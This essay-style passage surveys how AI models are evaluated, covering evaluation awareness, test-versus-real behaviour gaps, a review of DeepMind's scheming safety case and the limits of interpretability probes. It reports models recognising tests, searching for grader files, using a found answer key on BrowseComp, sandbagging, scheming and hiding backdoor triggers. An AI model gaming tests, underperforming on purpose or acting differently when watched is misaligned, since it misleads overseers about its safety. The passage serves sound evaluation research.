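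In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, held the type of task constant. They started from real sessions in which the institute's staff used Claude Code, summarised each task, and had the tested model do it again in a simulation, with a second model playing the user and the tools. They then gave three Claude models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked them to identify the simulated one. Most did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

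All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the other two models could also have used differences in style as a clue. That makes their poor results better evidence that the simulation was realistic.

The three models were much better at recognizing simulations when the task itself was suspicious. In another set of simulations, the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The models could tell these transcripts from the real coding sessions, and they often gave the high stakes as the reason. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by these models or by GPT-5, but a model that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well.

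A model's suspicion that it is being tested may be unavoidable and need not invalidate the test. Equally sensitive research would look just as suspicious in real use, and the model might behave the same way there. This argument holds only if the suspicion comes from the task itself, rather than from a flaw in the test such as a fake-looking file or an implausible user.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

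A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In the institute's sabotage scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so more often, in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases. But when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, though the researchers could not read its reasoning.

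The gap widened in the next model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by the institute that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

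Counting how often a model mentions being tested is common because it is easy. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam does this in safety evaluations and in public chat conversations. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Reflection still uses the comparison to support its conclusion that test recognition has not blatantly undermined its results, but the comparison cannot show that.

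A model's actions can reveal more than what it writes about tests. In a separate biology test, Beam searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers, but found none. An outside tester who runs the tools can see such searches in the agent's calls, even if the reasoning is hidden.

Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) report that adding or removing signs of this recognition changed how often some models acted covertly or complied with harmful requests. The size of the effect varies. Knecht and colleagues, cited in the first paper, found that adding or removing written statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available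 reasoning models.

Recognising a test can raise a model's score as well as improve its behaviour. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Comparing test-like and lifelike settings

A black-box tester can look for such changes without knowing what the model recognises. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the system the same tasks in two settings, one with typical signs of a test and one as close as possible to ordinary use. The evaluation differential is the rate of a behaviour in the first setting minus its rate in the second.

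An overall average can completely hide a difference between how a model behaves in test-like and lifelike settings. If half the runs use each setting, a model that always behaves correctly in test-like settings and never in lifelike ones scores 50%, the same as a model that behaves correctly half the time in both. More runs won't reveal the difference unless the results are reported separately for each setting.

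For the refund agent, the test-like version might have a customer called Test User 1 and an order numbered 12345. The lifelike version would have an ordinary name, a plausible order history and a typo or two. Suppose the agent breaks the refund policy in 3% of 500 test-like runs and 8% of 500 lifelike ones. If the runs are independent, the 5-point difference has a 95% interval from about 2 to 8 points, so the shop should not rely on the 3% figure.

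Details of the prompt could cause the difference even if the system did not recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention a gap of 24 percentage points in how readily models agreed with users, depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question. The shop would have to change the name, the order number and the typing errors one at a time to find out which mattered.

Finding no difference between the two versions is weaker evidence than finding one, because the lifelike version is still a test. A model that identified both as tests would behave the same in each, and only results from real use could then show that it behaves differently outside tests.

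Even a moderate difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use can reverse a conclusion about safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a model that schemes, or covertly pursues its own goals, in 5% of test runs, when the limit for real use is 10%. If the test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

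Google DeepMind has published a safety case, or structured argument, that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argues that a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most capable humans and enough situational awareness to understand its own circumstances. It tested Gemini on tasks that stand in for these abilities and concluded that the model lacked at least one of them.

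Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judge that the test results moderately support the claim that Gemini does poorly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

Several gaps separate the two claims. The situational-awareness tests are narrow, and the stealth tests are less independent of one another than their number suggests. The safety case doesn't specify which tools and stored context the model would have when in use, and it doesn't prove that Gemini was not sandbagging. The reviewers add that the tests record behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim is that the model lacks a dangerous ability. They conclude from experience in other safety-critical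 industries that behavioural tests of a black box cannot on their own justify a high-stakes decision to deploy.

The objection to input-output tests is convincing when they are used to claim that a model cannot do a task. A model can fail because it lacks the ability, because the prompt was poor, because it lacked a tool or because it held back (sandbagging), and the failure looks much the same in each case. But no method available today, including internal inspection, can prove that a model is not sandbagging.

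Some of the reviewers' other criticism is weaker. They argue that DeepMind has not established that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the most capable humans, and they give two counterexamples: the CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a faulty program that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about a model that causes harm deliberately. They do show that a single accepted change can get past ordinary human oversight, which DeepMind assumes will stop all but the most skilled people.

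DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the main text of the review doesn't report a response to the criticisms. In the safety case, DeepMind had already listed several weaknesses in its argument but said it still expected the conclusion to hold in the near future. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release Gemini or had published it only as research. They applied the standard for a release decision, which would be too strict for a research exercise.

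### What black-box tests do well

Black-box tests measure the behaviour that matters. If a refund agent pays the wrong customer, the harm comes from the tool call, whatever happened inside the model. Internal activity is useful evidence only as far as it helps predict or explain such actions.

A black-box test also covers the whole service. The faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in 2025 were in the servers and software that run the model, so inspecting its weights would not have revealed them. Inspecting the weights would also miss faults in a harness that ends conversations too early or treats a missing safety check as a pass.

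Outsiders can run input-output tests on closed systems, which is why Li and colleagues designed *EvalDetectBench* to need only ordinary access to a model. They regard methods that read a model's internal activity as a valuable complement, but outsiders can't use those methods on the leading commercial models.

Above all, a black-box test can refute a safety claim. For example, one payment to the wrong customer disproves the claim that an agent never pays the wrong customer. Refuting a claim about a failure rate takes more evidence, but often not much. Suppose a supplier promises a failure rate of at most 1%, and a shop finds 15 failures in 500 randomly chosen requests. If the promise were true, the chance of 15 or more failures would be at most about 0.02%.

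A refutation also usually holds even if the model recognised that it was being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that when a test shows a model can do something, the finding remains true for the conditions of the test, even if the model behaves differently elsewhere. The measured rate of the behaviour may still be higher or lower than the rate outside the test. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a simulation because it realises that its actions have no consequences.

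A search that finds no faults supports a safety claim only to the extent that it was likely to find any that existed. A good search can strongly support the claim that a system has no gradual weaknesses or doesn't fail under conditions that testers can name, but it provides almost no support for the claim that the system has no well-hidden trigger.

### What internal access adds

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can use a model's weights and internal activity can mount stronger attacks on it, interpret its behaviour more thoroughly and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities.

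Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate internal activity into English, are a newer example. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes two parts, one that turns a pattern of activity into a sentence and another that tries to rebuild the pattern from the sentence alone. Anthropic trains them together so that the rebuilt pattern matches the original.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave an ethical reason, without mentioning a test. However, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text produced "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool detected signs of test recognition more than 5% of the time, while the rate of recognition stated in outputs stayed near zero in most of the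 16.

Vishwarupe and colleagues report that the tool found such signs in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. If the tool tended to produce sentences about tests regardless of the input, the figure for real conversations should have been higher.

| Question | From inputs and outputs | With internal access |
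|---|---|---|
| Can the agent pay the wrong customer? | One such payment settles it | Adds little once a case is known |
| How often does one request lead to a rare failure? | Sampling, perhaps millions of times | Importance sampling needs far fewer runs |
| Does the model recognise a test without saying so? | The tester can ask, but the question may suggest the answer | The tester can look for signs in its activity |
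| Does recognition change its behaviour? | The tester can change the cues in the test | The tester can weaken or strengthen the recognition itself |
| Does it have a hidden trigger? | A search may find one but can't rule one out | The same, with more places to search |
| Do the harness, tools and servers work? | Tests of the live service can show faults | The model's internals don't cover them |

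Tools that examine a model's internal activity have their own errors. Anthropic's method translates the activity into sentences, and a second part tries to rebuild the activity from them. Training rewards sentences that make this rebuilding possible, but they need not be true. A tester also has no independent record of what the model recognised to check the translation against.

Probes have a similar weakness. Santos-Grueiro trained models to make it harder for probes to detect a cue for bad behaviour in their internal activity. In some experiments, the bad behaviour and the readable signal disappeared together. In the sleeper-agent experiments, the behaviour was suppressed but probes could still detect the cue. A probe's signal is therefore an unreliable guide to behaviour. Santos-Grueiro also warns that a negative probe result does not prove a model safe, because a different probe, or the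 same one in another part of the model, might have found something.

Researchers disagree about how quickly these tools will improve. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, which would make models much easier to understand than many people had thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but rejects the conclusion that interpretability is nearly solved. Neel Nanda, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes his team's shift to work it can test on practical safety tasks with today's models.

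Even if Cammarata's estimate is right, an inspector could know what most neurons do without knowing what the model will do with every input. A trigger could lie in the unexplained neurons, or in an unusual combination of neurons that each have an ordinary function. To rule out a trigger, the inspector would have to understand how the model's parts work together on untried inputs.
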